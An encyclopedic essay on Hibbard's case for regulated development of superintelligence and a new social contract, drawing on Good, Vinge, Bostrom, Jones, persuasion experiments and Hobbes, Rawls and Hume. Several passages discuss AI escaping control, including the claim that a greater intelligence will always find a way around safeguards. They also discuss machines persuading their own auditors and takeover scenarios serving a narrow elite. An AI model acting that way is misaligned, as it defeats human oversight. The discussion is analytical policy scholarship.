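# Regulated Development of the Singularity and the Case for a New Social Contract

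## The argument and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people design still better machines, and people can no longer predict the changes that follow. Among writers who take the prospect seriously, some would have governments forbid the work, and others would leave it to whoever can pay for it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has argued since 2001 for a middle course, which he came to call regulated development, in which people may build the technology but only under rules that the public makes and enforces. He also argues that the social contract, meaning the laws, morals and conventions under which people live together, must change so that everyone has a say in what the machines do and everyone gains from them.

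### Singularity, superintelligence and takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations of the passage omit this condition.

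Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its name. John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reserved the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that an entity that did this faster still would begin a period as foreign to people as human history is to animals, and that forecasts made beforehand would be worthless. Besides a thinking computer, he listed large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as possible routes to such intelligence.

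A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or enhanced, that is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the threshold at a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He distinguished this from two earlier stages, a machine about as intelligent as an average person and a machine more intelligent than any person. The singularity, in what he took to be the core sense of the word, is the process by which machines advance from those stages to superintelligence, with each generation building the next. Superintelligence could conceivably arrive without a singularity if human engineers reached it through slow work over centuries.

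Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence, and people dispute how long it takes. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a hard one takes days or months. In a May 2003 message, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished people who expected a radical insight in AI design and then rapid self-improvement by one particular system from people who expected true AI to arrive gradually. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered the message in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a gradual case in which some humans stay ahead of the machines for fifty years and have that time to test them and build institutions.

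A simple calculation shows why anyone takes the hard version seriously. Suppose that machines as able as human engineers design computer chips, and that they need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so any number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop this at some point, that a gain in speed is not a gain in intelligence, and that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. For the step from better-than-human machines to superintelligence, he cautiously assumed "within decades", thought "within years" not unreasonable, and noted that some would say days.

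### Hibbard and his texts

Hibbard came to the subject from outside. According to the alumni magazine On Wisconsin, he took three degrees at the university, joined its Space Science and Engineering Center in 1978, and worked for 26 years on the center's large projects, which included advanced visualization software. AI had interested him since the mid-1960s. He retired two years after publishing his first book on it and has since written and spoken about AI and its ethics full time. His case for regulated development stands mainly in five places:

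- February 2001: Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, first called for regulation in place of a ban.
- 2002: Hibbard, in *Super-Intelligent Machines*, gave the book-length version, with a chapter on "Public Education and Control".
- May 2003: Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) for ignoring politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke for the institute's approach, replied within a day, and Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, began a mailing-list quarrel that ran to the end of the month.
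- July 2005: Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a draft, brought in Hobbes and Rawls.
- January 2008: Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, published the fullest statement, in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

The quarrel did not last. According to the dated list of writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, on Hibbard's website, the Singularity Institute gave him a prize in 2012 for the best safety paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence. That December he became a research associate at the institute, under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list also includes many letters and articles on AI that the *New York Times* did not print, the last of them in 2023.

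### The social contract

In social contract theory, the rules of a society are terms that all its members have reason to accept. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who compete and look after themselves will fight if they have no common rules. Each person therefore has a reason to accept limits on what he may do in return for peace, provided that the others accept them too. Hobbes gave rulers and subjects different rights. According to Hibbard's 2005 draft, modern societies have moved to a contract in which everyone has the same rights, apart from the special powers of offices that people hold temporarily.

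John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), changed the conditions under which people agree to the social contract. He asked what terms they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would hold. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they would have good reason to care how the poor live. In Hibbard's summary, they would choose the most freedom for each person that is compatible with the freedom of others, and the distribution of wealth that most benefits the worst off.

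Hobbes's and Rawls's versions of the social contract apply differently when the parties are very unequal. Hobbes's bargain holds among people who need peace from one another, so a mind with nothing to fear from humans would have no motive to agree to it. Rawls's test still applies to such a mind, or to its owner, who should ask which terms would be acceptable to someone without a machine, but nothing in the test compels the owner to ask. Hibbard uses Hobbes to explain where ethics comes from and Rawls to say what it should aim at. He connects the two by claiming that the contract has moved slowly toward equality, citing the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and the spread of public schooling and welfare, and he wants that movement to continue.

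### The argument in six steps

Hibbard spread his case over several texts and changed the emphasis from one to the next. In order, it runs as follows.

1. People will build machines far more intelligent than themselves, probably in this century. (A prediction.)
2. The technology can bring health, long life and wealth without work, and these benefits are worth the risks. (A prediction, then a value judgement.)
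3. It will break assumptions on which the present social contract rests. (A prediction.)
4. The companies and governments that build the machines will give them their own values. (A prediction.)
5. A ban will fail. (A prediction.)
6. A public movement must therefore secure regulation and a new social contract. (A value judgement, and the conclusion.)

Hibbard bases the first step on neuroscience. Researchers keep finding correlations between what brains do and what minds do. If brains did not explain minds, these correlations would be coincidences, which he calls absurd. He argues that people will eventually learn to build whatever has a physical explanation. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously, allowing for "defeaters" such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Vinge described how the singularity might never happen. Single neurons may compute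 far more than most people suppose. If so, the hardware of 1993 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress in hardware might level off before closing the gap.

Predictions of when the singularity will arrive have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. In 1996, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Hibbard wrote in the 2001 column that intelligent machines would come "within about 100 years", and thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 30 years was too optimistic. By 2018 he was deferring to Kurzweil, who predicted human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Hibbard's argument can still hold if the date is wrong, as long as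 there is time for a political response.

The benefits in the second step are forecasts, but the 2008 article also claims that they are clearly worth the risks. Forecasts can't establish that claim, because a reader could expect all the benefits and still prefer to do without them.

The assumptions in the third step are that all humans have roughly the same intelligence and motives, and that their lifespans are limited and roughly equal. Hibbard expects superintelligence, designed motives and indefinite life to make these assumptions false.

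The fourth step depends on Hibbard's view of how minds work. A learning system has reinforcement values, also called rewards, which are the things it learns to bring about. An animal's values include food and the absence of pain, while a machine's are whatever its builder chooses. In the 2003 critique, Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers that only wealthy organizations could own. He therefore expected corporations to choose profit as their machines' value and governments to choose political and military power, whatever their researchers preferred.

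Hibbard's case against a ban was a reply to Bill Joy, who in a 2000 article had urged society to give up intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, a course he called relinquishment. Hibbard argued that voters in democracies would find wealth without work too tempting to refuse, and that general advances in technology would make it increasingly easy for an outlaw group to build intelligent machines undetected. Vinge had gone further. He thought each advance brought such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

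These predictions don't establish the conclusion on their own, because someone could accept them all and be content to see a few owners run the world. Hibbard's conclusion about what must be done also depends on his judgement that equality is worth preserving and that the machines should serve everybody. His new contract applies this judgement by allowing a mind to greatly exceed human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

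The conclusion also depends on the factual premise that regulation can succeed where a ban cannot, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. Vinge said that his reasoning about bans also counts against regulation, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unregulated rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Hibbard answers that people like safety rules for cars and household chemicals because the rules make the products serve them better, and he expects them to like rules for intelligent machines for the same reason. He adds that governments should fund regulated research so that it outpaces illegal research, and sign treaties to spread the rules abroad. The first answer works for a single democracy, but between rival states the case depends entirely on the treaties, about which he says little. When Yudkowsky challenged him to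 name one enforceable regulation that would help, Hibbard admitted that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, not on confidence that he knew how to regulate, though he did then produce a draft.

Speed alone could defeat Hibbard's plan, which relies on a soft takeoff, or at least a visible one. In the 2005 draft he conceded that if the intelligence explosion follows quickly once intelligent machines begin to affect the public, those who control the machines may control the world before informed voters have agreed on a policy. He hoped for delay because he thought a superintelligence would need an accurate model of the human world and could learn one only through long contact with people, which is slow and hard to hide.

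### Machines in AI research by December 2026

Good's explosion begins when machines take over the design of machines, so the closest available measure is how much AI research they already do. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave in September about its own product. An outside check followed on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a study based on internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic had allowed. METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the speed-up as 1.9 times since October 2025 on the company's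 own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and called that share highly uncertain too. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, though in informal polls some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. Even the 1.9 figure may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default rise further. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but did not say which. Outsiders can verify little of this, because Anthropic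 redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

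## What a singularity promises and threatens

The pace of AI research inside one company matters to everyone else because the machines might later help or harm them. In the 2008 article, Hibbard presents the new technologies as extensions of things people already do, such as exercising to live longer, studying to improve their minds and saving for retirement. With the right social contract, he expects people to have perpetual good health and to spend their days with family and friends instead of commuting and working. He also expects them to have the company of minds that tell funnier jokes, cook better food, know more science and "love us better than any ordinary human can". People who enhanced their brains would understand the world more deeply and might travel across the universe.

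In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every cell of a tumor without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restoring old bodies to youthful health. He adds that a superintelligence on humanity's side could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

There is some evidence for faster science, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covers only AI development. Medicine is slower because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. For this reason, even Bostrom doubts that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, would cut death rates quickly.

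### Nine threats and opportunities

In the 2005 draft, Hibbard listed nine matters that he expected to compete for public attention once people took intelligent machines seriously:

1. Machines outcompete people for work until unemployment reaches 100%.
2. Machines produce wealth for everyone without work, which leaves more time for family and friends.
3. A dependent and idle population degenerates.
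4. Machines rule or own the world, for themselves or, more likely, for a human elite.
5. Armies can fight without risking their citizens' lives, but wars become politically easy, which endangers peace and in the end the citizens' own safety and freedom.
6. People befriend machines that are clearly conscious, which threatens religious beliefs about the uniqueness of the human soul.
7. Machines create perfect virtual reality entertainment, and people may become addicted to it.
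8. Scientific knowledge expands greatly, but nobody can predict what the new knowledge will be.
9. People use prosthetic machines to become more intelligent and live longer, and endanger everyone else if they keep their natural selfishness and their fear of outsiders.

The first three entries describe different sides of the same event, in which machines do all the work. Whether that is a disaster depends on who receives what the machines produce and on what people then do with their time. The fourth entry, by contrast, combines two quite different dangers in one sentence. Hibbard also warns readers to be skeptical of any discussion of life after the singularity, including his own.

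### Three separate dangers

A system escapes control when it pursues something that nobody wanted, including its builder. Hibbard accepts Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always find a way around safeguards designed by a lesser one, so he would rather choose the machine's motives than try to contain it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reports that they think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom and want a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. In this scenario builders die along with everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it, though optimistic builders may still underestimate the risk.

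The second danger is a system that works perfectly but serves only the interests of a few owners. Hibbard's 2008 article compares this to a multinational mining company whose operations poison people living near the mine. The stockholders would be horrified by such behavior in their own lives, but it happens in distant communities that they never see. He expects the future owners of superintelligent agents to be similarly detached, and the agents themselves to lack the compassion that sometimes restrains human employees. He also expects intelligent weapons to let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, who can now refuse to fight. Better methods of controlling machines don't protect against this danger and, if anything, make it worse, because an obedient machine is more useful to its owner.

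Social decline, the third danger, could follow even if the machines were safe and everyone shared the wealth. Hibbard says little about it beyond naming idleness and addiction, but the 2005 draft gives grounds for a stronger worry. It cites Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", which holds that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure and not by striving for immediate pleasure. Hibbard concludes that machines should care about people's long-term satisfaction and that schools should teach people to avoid the trap, but neither measure gives anyone a purpose. The promised company of better minds may add to the problem, since people whose machine friends are funnier and more loving have less reason to put up with other people. How serious this danger is remains a guess, because no society has yet lived without work.

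The three dangers need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Confining the work to a few well-guarded laboratories would leave fewer places from which a system could escape, but it would also give the owners of those laboratories more power. Spreading the technology widely would have the opposite effects.

### Knowing people and persuading them

Hibbard proposed a way to measure the power involved in the second danger. Because an IQ of a million has no clear meaning, he suggested counting how many people a mind can know well. A human can know about 200. He saw no limit for machines, and in 2008 he expected the search histories on Google's servers to grow into detailed models of hundreds of millions of minds, and eventually billions. Politicians and traders rely on statistics about the population, but a machine with such models would know the political and economic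 behavior of almost every individual.

The measure counts acquaintances but doesn't show how much influence they give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured influence directly, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, usually for about a quarter of an hour, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Relative to that group, the AI persuaders moved opinion by about 14 points, members of the public by 4.7, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, four of them world champions, did worse than the AI although they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practicing against the AI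 that had beaten them, they were still about four points behind.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI won mainly by volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

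These results fit the part of Hibbard's measure about talking with many people at once better than the part about knowing them well. The AI's advantage came from its speed, which would also let it hold many conversations at once, and not from familiarity, since the participants and their partners were strangers. The effect of a single conversation was also mostly temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Unlike most targets of a political campaign, the participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation. A lasting influence would probably require repeated contact, but hundreds of millions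 of people already talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which this could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and states could buy the best persuaders. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. This second possibility is a mild version of Hibbard's narrow owner and doesn't require superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and activists against richer rivals. They also connect persuasion with the first danger, since a system with its own aims could use persuasion on its auditors.

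### Weighing growth against extinction

Hibbard declared the benefits "clearly worth the risks" without a calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how long a society should keep using AI in the simplest version of the choice, where it either makes everyone richer or kills everyone.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. (Jones says that he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade.) The society should continue as long as

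δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume c a year. The left side is what people could lose by continuing for another year, and the right side is what they gain. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, continuing is worthwhile until v(c) reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should stop at once.

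When the society should stop then depends on how quickly v(c) rises as people get richer. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's satisfaction than to a poor person's, while the rich person has a more valuable life to lose. The parameter γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, v(c) rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, during which the risk of extinction accumulates to about one in three. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. The society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

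Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether to stop developing it, because they value additional wealth differently. Rich and poor people can disagree for the same reason. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and would more readily risk their lives for it.

In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the technology. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, first for 10% growth and then for a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite. He repeated both calculations assuming that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

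| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower two rows. When γ is above 1, consumption can raise satisfaction only up to a ceiling, and people who are fairly rich are already close to it. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

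Longer lives change the answer because the ceiling does not limit the value of extra years. People who accept a risk of death now in exchange for a lower risk later are giving up some expected years of life to gain others. Jones discounts the future by the death rate plus another 1% a year, so halving deaths lowers the total discount from 2% to 1.5%. This makes a constant stream of good years worth a third more, which by itself would justify a risk of about 25%. That is why the figures for halved deaths in the lower two rows are all a little above 25%, with or without infinite consumption.

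In one example with a singularity and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if deaths halve. Hibbard's promise of indefinite health is therefore a much stronger reason to take risks than his promise of wealth, at least for people whose γ is 2 or more. Jones admits that the model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would find the first much worse.

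### The cost of delay

Bostrom starts from the about 170,000 people who die every day from disease, aging and other causes while the wait for superintelligence continues. Critics of the race to build it compare the race to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation that a heart patient is considering. If the patient refuses the operation, the disease will eventually kill him.

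In his first calculation, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now at a risk x of killing everyone would therefore lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the largest acceptable risk would be 33%.

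Waiting makes sense if it makes the launch safer, and the best delay depends partly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50%. How much people care about the distant future can matter even more. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, someone who values all future years equally should launch at once, while someone who discounts them by 3% a year should wait 29 years. When safety research halves the risk every year, both should wait about four years.

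Bostrom also argues that a pause is most valuable near the end of development. Researchers who have the finished system can test it and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve quickly for some months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then hold it back for months or a few years. He also lists ways pauses could do harm. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and secret or military programs may continue while civilian work stops. Enforcement could require a controlling state, or a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. He does not claim that his calculations settle policy. In the working paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version posted for online discussion he calls it only "plausible".

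Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. It leaves out future generations, whose loss would be the main harm of extinction on many moral views. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that, besides long and healthy lives for themselves, people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A reply agreed but noted that people also love their parents, who would gain if superintelligence came sooner. The essay *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Its writer is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, although by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from haste than the young.

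A more important omission for Hibbard's argument is that neither Bostrom's basic calculation nor Jones's model includes an outcome in which the machine works but serves only its owner. In Bostrom's calculation the launch either kills everyone or rejuvenates everyone, and in Jones's model the survivors all get richer together. Suppose the treatment reached one person in a hundred and the rest lived as long as before. The average life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 54 years, and the same arithmetic would justify a risk of about 25%, down from 97%. The other ninety-nine people would face the danger and get no benefit. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want an early launch, but that holds only if they get the treatment. He sets aside whether the leading country or the people behind the launch would gain more than others, and the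 case for haste is incomplete without an answer.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Jones and Bostrom both assume that something dramatic happens when the technology arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject that assumption. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and use "normal" as a description of present AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they did not claim it was boring or unimportant. They think people can keep control of AI without radically new institutions.

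The argument depends on separating what a technology can do from what people do with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk, describes a sequence in which people invent a method, build products based on it, and then adopt the products and adapt to them. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Narayanan stresses that the gap between the two is large and adds that tests of a model do not show whether the products are useful. On this view, METR's finding about Anthropic concerns the first stage and is little evidence of how soon hospitals or factories will change.

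If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, delay would do less harm than Bostrom's figures imply, because the cures would take decades to reach most people whatever the launch date. Governments would also have the time that Hibbard's plan needs, but less reason to rewrite the social contract. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that doesn't show the essay is false. The reply also insists that work on governance and on aligning AI with human aims is urgent.

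A better objection is that slow adoption would delay the three dangers to different degrees. Mass idleness would require machines in nearly every workplace, so it should come gradually if it comes at all. A small group of owners would need fewer customers to become dangerous, and an army could adopt a weapon on its own. A system that escaped control inside a laboratory would need no customers. Persuasion falls somewhere in between, because a campaign must still get people to talk with its chatbot, while a company may already have one that people use every week.

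## The assumptions of the social contract that would fail

Whether intelligent machines spread in months or in decades, they would enter societies whose laws assume that everybody is an ordinary human. Hibbard's three assumptions are that people have roughly equal intelligence, similar motives, and limited lives of similar length. Each supports different institutions, some of which would be easier to repair than others.

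### Roughly equal intelligence

People differ in intelligence, but Hibbard thinks the differences are small compared with what they have in common. His example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. By 2008 computers had matched the chess skill that sets him apart from other people, but they were still far from matching the speech and movement he shares with them. A computer beat Kasparov in 1997, but machines took another quarter of a century to hold a good conversation.

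Equal opportunity in a competitive economy depends on the assumption that competitors are similar enough for effort and luck to matter. If some of them could buy brains a thousand times better, everyone else would have almost no chance, even if nobody broke a rule.

Hibbard thinks equal political rights also depend on people having roughly similar intelligence. He expects the most intelligent minds to grasp large-scale social interactions in a "single thought", so an ordinary person couldn't understand two of them discussing the economy. If their motives were like those of people today, they would exclude ordinary humans from important decisions as adults now exclude children. But voters' rights depend less on understanding everything than on being able to check and dismiss those who do. Most voters can't follow a technical argument about interest rates now, yet they still have a say because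 they can remove the politicians who appoint the experts. A much more intelligent mind would be harder to check, and perhaps harder to dismiss.

The assumption is much older than Hibbard. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes based natural equality partly on people's ability to harm one another. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, and his evidence was that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom. His more serious argument was that prudence comes from experience, "which equal time equally bestows on all men". That would not hold for a mind that thought a thousand times faster than its neighbors or had lived a thousand years. Hobbes also left science out of the comparison, because very few people have it, and science is where a superintelligence would probably have its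 greatest advantage.

In Hobbes's account, equality leads people both to fight and to agree to a social contract that ends the fighting. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, and fear drives each to attack first. They have a reason to make peace only because nobody is strong enough to be safe.

### Shared motives

Hibbard observes that tax codes and other laws make many assumptions about human motives, but he doesn't work through an example. Criminal penalties are probably the clearest one. Fines deter people who want money, and prison deters people who hate confinement. A machine that cared only about profit would respond to fines, perhaps more consistently than people do, but it would treat them as a cost. If an offense brought in $200,000 and carried a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine would be only $100,000, and the machine would commit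 the offense. Many people would refuse because they would feel guilty or ashamed, and the law relies on this restraint to keep the number of offenses manageable.

Hibbard thinks humans evolved these feelings because cooperation helps individuals survive. He cites the Wason selection test, a logic puzzle that most people usually fail but solve when it is worded as a social obligation. He takes this as evidence that human brains have special processes for detecting cheats. A designed mind need not have these feelings or processes. He points out that nobody wrote the social contract with a party in mind that is highly intelligent but has no compassion.

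Hobbes named three passions that incline people to peace: the fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life, and the hope of earning one by work. A machine with backup copies might lack even these selfish motives, in which case threats and rewards would have little effect on it.

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the sociologist James Hughes used his family's gecko to show how foreign another mind can be. He estimated that he shared 60% of his DNA with it, but in ten years he had never felt that they communicated. He expected artificial minds to be similarly alien. Today's chatbots learn from human writing and communicate with people far better than a gecko does, but a machine can talk like a person without having human goals.

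Hibbard also sees an opportunity here. In the 2005 draft, he notes that communist societies "failed miserably" when they tried to create a new kind of human, whereas people who build machines are free to design the machines' natures. They could leave out compassion or include more of it than any human has.

### Limited and similar lives

A pension is a promise to pay until death, so its cost depends on how long people live. Suppose savings earn nothing after inflation, and a person works for 40 years and then lives for another 20. Saving a third of each year's pay keeps spending level for life. If the person lives for 200 years after retiring, the share rises to five sixths. With a return of 2% a year after inflation, savings equal to fifty years' spending would last forever. Indefinite life therefore need not ruin pension funds, but few people could retire at 65.

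Longer lives would also change how severe a punishment is. Twenty years in prison is a quarter of an 80-year life but less than 2% of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation. It would also be harder to judge whether a society is fair. As *Justice and the Elderly* explains, Rawls compared what people could expect over whole lifetimes, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel wanted egalitarians to compare lives "as a whole, from birth to death". If lives had no end, there would be no whole life to compare, and a government could always tell people who are badly off that their turn will come later.

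Hibbard is most concerned about wealth. Inheritance taxes are supposed to stop family fortunes from growing indefinitely, but they take effect only when somebody dies. He points out that some people are already nearly a million times as rich as the average. If they could buy correspondingly better brains and live indefinitely, he expects they would eventually "own and rule the world".

He gives no dates, but a simple calculation supplies them. In a world of eight billion people, a fortune 800,000 times the average is one ten-thousandth of all wealth. Suppose that it grows at 5% a year while total wealth grows with the economy at 2%. It equals the whole after t years, where

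(1.05 / 1.02)^t = 10,000

This gives t = ln 10,000 / ln (1.05 / 1.02), or about 318 years. If the fortune grows at 10%, t is about 122 years, roughly the longest human life on record.

The calculation ignores spending and taxes. A 40% tax on the returns would reduce growth from 5% to 3% and lengthen the wait to about 944 years. If the owner also spent 1% of the fortune each year, its share of total wealth would stop rising. Returns would also fall, because a very large investor runs out of good investments. Nor can the growth rates plausibly stay constant until the end. After about 294 years the owner would have half of everything. If that half still grew at 5% while the total grew at 2%, everyone else's wealth would have to shrink by 1% a year.

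Death normally interrupts the process because heirs divide the money, pay tax on it, and often manage it worse. Suppose a fortune passes to two heirs every 30 years, after a 40% inheritance tax. At 5% growth, each heir starts with about 72% of the share of total wealth that the parent started with, so the fortune gradually breaks up. At 10%, each heir starts with almost three times the parent's share. Death and taxes would then fail to stop the fortune's share from growing, even if people lived no longer than they do now.

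The rate of return therefore matters more than lifespan, so Hibbard's worry depends more on better brains than on longer lives. Companies and charitable foundations can already last indefinitely, and none has come close to owning the world. A government could replace the inheritance tax with a yearly one. In the example, a yearly tax of about 3% of the fortune would keep the fortune's share steady at 5% growth, and a tax of about 7% would do so at 10%. This is probably the easiest of the three assumptions to do without, as long as the government acts before the owners are rich enough to control it.

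### What the weak can claim from a bargain

Taxing the strong or giving everybody a vote assumes that the strong owe something to the weak. David Hume doubted that they always do. In *Of Justice*, he imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans should treat them gently out of common humanity but would owe them no justice, because justice exists for its usefulness, and restraint toward the creatures would be useless to the stronger side. They would have no right to keep anything humans wanted. Hume would not call this relationship a society, since society "supposes a degree of equality".

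If superintelligent machines or their owners took the place of the humans in this example, ordinary people would take the place of the creatures. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status, but they are not parties to the conventions that create rights and do not benefit from them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's paragraph about the creatures controversial and treats rough equality of power as one of his conditions for justice.

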